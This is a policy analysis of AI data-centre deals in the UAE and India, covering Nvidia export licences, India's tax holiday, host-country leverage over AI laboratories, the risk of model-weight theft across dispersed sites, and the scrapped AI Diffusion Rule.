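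In return for Nvidia's chips, the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. A White House fact sheet from May 2025 said the Emirates would build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as their own, so to host 5 GW they would have to help pay for at least 10 GW in total. They also promised stronger protection against the diversion of American technology. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements.

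At full size, the campus could use electricity equal to as much as a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

The war on Iran has since led officials to reconsider the design. After American and Israeli air strikes began in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March these attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

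The Straits Times reports that sources expect the first phase to continue with added protection, and the rest to become a network of sites around the country instead of a single campus. Officials are considering air defences, underground buildings and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not determine how the changes might affect the cost or timetable.

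### India's tax holiday and data-centre deals

India's 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047. The Press Information Bureau's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026) explains that India will not tax the income these companies earn from customers outside India if they serve them through an Indian data centre. They must buy the data-centre service from an Indian company and sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller, both of which still pay tax.

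If the foreign group owns the Indian data-centre company, the company can declare a profit of 15% of its costs and avoid detailed checks by the tax authorities. Suppose the data centre costs 100 a year to run, and its foreign parent earns 300 from customers outside India. The subsidiary charges the parent 115, and India taxes the profit of 15 at about 25%, collecting a little under 4. The parent has 185 left before its other costs, and India taxes none of it.

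In August Parliament relaxed the conditions. The government no longer has to list each eligible foreign company and data centre, and the relief now extends to data centres that an Indian company leases instead of owning, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*. India thus gave up a chance to examine each foreign company before granting the relief. It can still set further conditions for data centres, as Rao notes in *India’s Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Act 2026*, so it might yet demand security checks or incident reports.

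In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to become the first customer of HyperVault, the data-centre business of Tata Consultancy Services, starting with 100 MW and possibly growing to 1 GW. OpenAI says this will let its most advanced models run in India and meet customers' requirements about where their data stays. It also planned offices in Mumbai and Bengaluru, according to Zee Business' *OpenAI, TCS and Tata Group partner to build AI infrastructure in India*. Anthropic had announced a Bengaluru office in October 2025.

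In September HyperVault secured 264 acres in Hyderabad for a campus of up to 1 GW, which it will build in phases as customers need it (The Pioneer's *TCS’s HyperVault to build Rs 70,000 Cr AI data centre in Hyderabad* (2026)). The campus will cost up to $7.4 billion (The Express Tribune's *India's TCS unit to invest up to $7.4 billion* (2026)). Hyderabad's state, Telangana, competed with five other states for the project, according to The Pioneer's *Tata group to build 1GW AI data centre campus in Hyderabad* (2026). The moving-cost model predicts this kind of competition for unbuilt data centres.

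Most of the capacity in both countries is still a plan:

| Project | Announced size | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 GW, including 1 GW for Stargate UAE | Buildings complete for the first 200 MW (December 2026) |
| OpenAI's capacity from HyperVault | 100 MW, possibly 1 GW | Agreement announced (February 2026) |
| HyperVault's Hyderabad campus | Up to 1 GW | Land secured (September 2026) |
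| India's cloud data centres as a whole | Four to five times current capacity by 2030 | About 1,280 MW in place (February 2026) |

The two HyperVault rows may overlap, since OpenAI could use the Hyderabad campus. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have pledged a combined $80.5 billion for Indian data centres, according to *India Rises as Global Data Centre Hub Amid US, Europe Capacity Crunch* (2026), a news agency's summary of research by ICICI Securities. The same research counts more than 10.5 GW of planned capacity for which developers have so far only acquired land, about eight times the capacity India had in February.

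### How much leverage a host gets

Leicht argues that hosting a laboratory's compute gives a country leverage because it can switch off the site, enforce a contract for access to the laboratory's models, and tax the activity. He compares such countries to oil exporters, which have often had influence while supplying less than a tenth of the world's oil.

Leicht expects prices to rise everywhere if a group of countries shuts down 10% of the world's compute for running models. The size of the rise would depend on how easily customers could use less. If they cut their use by 0.5% for every 1% increase in price, prices would rise by roughly 20%. A single site gives a host much less power. If the Emirates shut down 200 MW, a laboratory with 10 GW of compute would lose only 2% of it and could keep running the same model elsewhere.

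A host that shut down a company's data centres would lose money too, and other companies would hesitate to build there. The host would also need new chips every few years, and Washington could refuse to license them. The Iranian attacks give companies another reason to keep spare capacity in other countries, so a shutdown would disrupt them less.

A contract for access is more promising as protection against a company's commercial decisions than against American government orders. Suppose OpenAI promised Indian customers its latest model and then sent the capacity to higher-paying customers elsewhere. India could threaten to close the data centre until OpenAI kept its promise. The threat would work less well against an order like the one that shut off two Anthropic models in June, because OpenAI would probably obey it and accept the loss of the Indian site.

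A host with working chips could still use them for open-weight models after such an order, provided its law let it take over the machines. Leicht similarly argues that a country with its own data centres can at least keep running the models it has.

Tax supports his case least, as he partly concedes. He expected hosts to need large tax breaks to compete with low American rates, but thought even a small share of a frontier laboratory's profits could become valuable. India's tax holiday gives up most of that share for two decades. India still collects tax from the Indian companies involved, and gets construction work and jobs.

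### Who controls the chips and models

| What | Who controls it | What the host can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Their owner, subject to American export law | Inspect or seize them under its own law, but not replace them without a supplier |
| Model weights | The laboratory, also subject to American law | Ask for access, or make it a condition of operating |
| Land, electricity and permits | The host government and local companies | Close the site or set conditions for its use |

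The host's power to stop a model therefore ends at its border, unlike the American government's power over Fable 5. If the Emirates closed the Abu Dhabi site to stop a dangerous model, OpenAI's data centres in Texas could keep running it.

Officials in a host country can count the chips that arrive at a data centre and measure its electricity use. A large training run may keep thousands of chips busy for weeks, whereas demand from users tends to rise and fall during the day, so power records might reveal that a company was training a new model. The records would not show whether the model could help someone attack a hospital's computers. To find that out, officials would have to test the model, and the published terms of the Emirati and Indian deals mention no right to do that. Both governments could test a public model as ordinary customers without hosting anything.

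The Emirates are better placed than India to learn more about the models they host, because their national security adviser controls the company building the site. India would have to rely on Tata or pass a law that lets inspectors in. Its government's AI guidelines of November 2025 relied mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures. Keeping Indian customers' data in the country may protect their privacy, but officials learn little from it about the model that processes the data.

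To win these projects, the Emirates offered investment and gave up their AI ties to China, and India gave up tax revenue. Neither government is known to have given up a safety rule. Their experience is therefore evidence that governments compete hard for data centres, but not that this competition has weakened AI safety rules.

### The danger of spreading models abroad

Putting compute abroad also creates a security problem. To run a model in a foreign data centre, a laboratory normally has to put a copy of the weights there. A thief with access to the machines could then steal the weights.

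Storing model weights at more sites raises the risk of theft. If each data centre has a 1% chance of a theft in a year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft across 20 sites is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Dispersing the Emirati campus would make it harder to destroy with missiles, but security staff would have to protect more places.

The host government might itself seize the chips or pressure local staff, and American officials could not simply send inspectors to stop it. G42's closeness to the Emirati government makes this worry more serious, although it would also help the Emirates keep other intruders out.

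Chinese companies can also use advanced chips abroad without taking them to China. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of Malaysia, where ByteDance was expected to lease 628 MW of data-centre capacity by 2027. American officials feared that a company could train a model abroad and send the weights to China.

Despite these risks, a closely guarded data centre in Abu Dhabi could protect model weights better than a carelessly run one in Texas. They are therefore a stronger reason to require good security everywhere than to keep all compute at home. But security rules cannot stop a host government that has decided to seize a site.

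### The AI Diffusion Rule and what replaced it

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to limit these risks with the AI Diffusion Rule, which put countries into three groups. Eighteen allies, including Britain and Japan, could buy advanced chips almost freely. Countries under arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, could not buy them. India, the Emirates and most other countries faced quotas.

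CSIS puts the basic quota at 49,901 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, for each country through 2027. Small orders did not count towards the quota. A local company that met strict security standards could have up to about 100,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by the end of 2027.

American companies could also build in these countries with special permission, but had to keep:

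- at least half of their AI compute in the United States;
- at least 75% in the United States and the other favoured countries;
- no more than 7% in any one country in the middle group.

The last limit would have been a serious obstacle to a project like Stargate UAE. Using electrical power as a rough measure, an American company that owned the whole 1 GW site would have needed more than 14 GW worldwide to stay below 7%. For the full 5 GW campus, it would have needed about 71 GW.

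The rule also covered model weights. Outside the embargoed countries, only companies based in the favoured group could store the weights of the most powerful closed models, and only in data centres that met strict security standards, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Open-weight models were exempt.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule, which it called "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", and promised a simpler one. It announced the Emirati deal the same month. Older licensing requirements remained, including those for chips going to the Emirates, but India had not generally needed a licence before the rule. The administration also told exporters to watch for signs of smuggling and warned that they might need a licence if they knew a customer's model could support Chinese military intelligence.

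Negotiated deals now do part of what the rule would have done. Under their deal, the Emirates had to distance themselves from Chinese technology, much as the rule would have required of local companies seeking to exceed the basic quota. But the old quantity limits are gone. By CSIS's conversion, the basic quota for a whole country equalled about 13,200 GB300 chips, and the November 2025 licence allowed G42 alone more than two and a half times as many. The investment in American data centres is a new kind of condition, which benefits the American economy but does not make the chips in Abu Dhabi more secure.

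Since July 2025 the administration has also promoted exports of complete packages of American chips, software and models. A negotiated deal can suit a country's circumstances better than a quota. But the Diffusion Rule's security standards were public, while outsiders can judge the protection in Abu Dhabi only from short official summaries.

### Whether refused countries would turn to China

Seven Republican senators argued in April 2025 that the Diffusion Rule would push countries towards "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes, according to Jenner & Block. CSIS thought some countries might instead cooperate on an independent set of chips and models good enough for their needs. It also warned that exempting open-weight models from the rule would encourage countries to use such models, with China as the leading supplier.

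The argument is weaker for chips than for models. Huawei was at least one generation behind Nvidia when CSIS wrote, and Anthropic estimates that Huawei's total capacity is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. China would struggle to fill a 5 GW campus abroad while its own laboratories were short of chips. A country that Washington refused would probably have to accept a smaller or slower data centre.

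Chinese models are much easier to get, and the best open-weight ones are only a few months behind the leading American models. Washington would have less influence over a country that came to rely on them. That is a good reason to sell chips to friendly governments, but Washington can still limit the quantity and require security checks.
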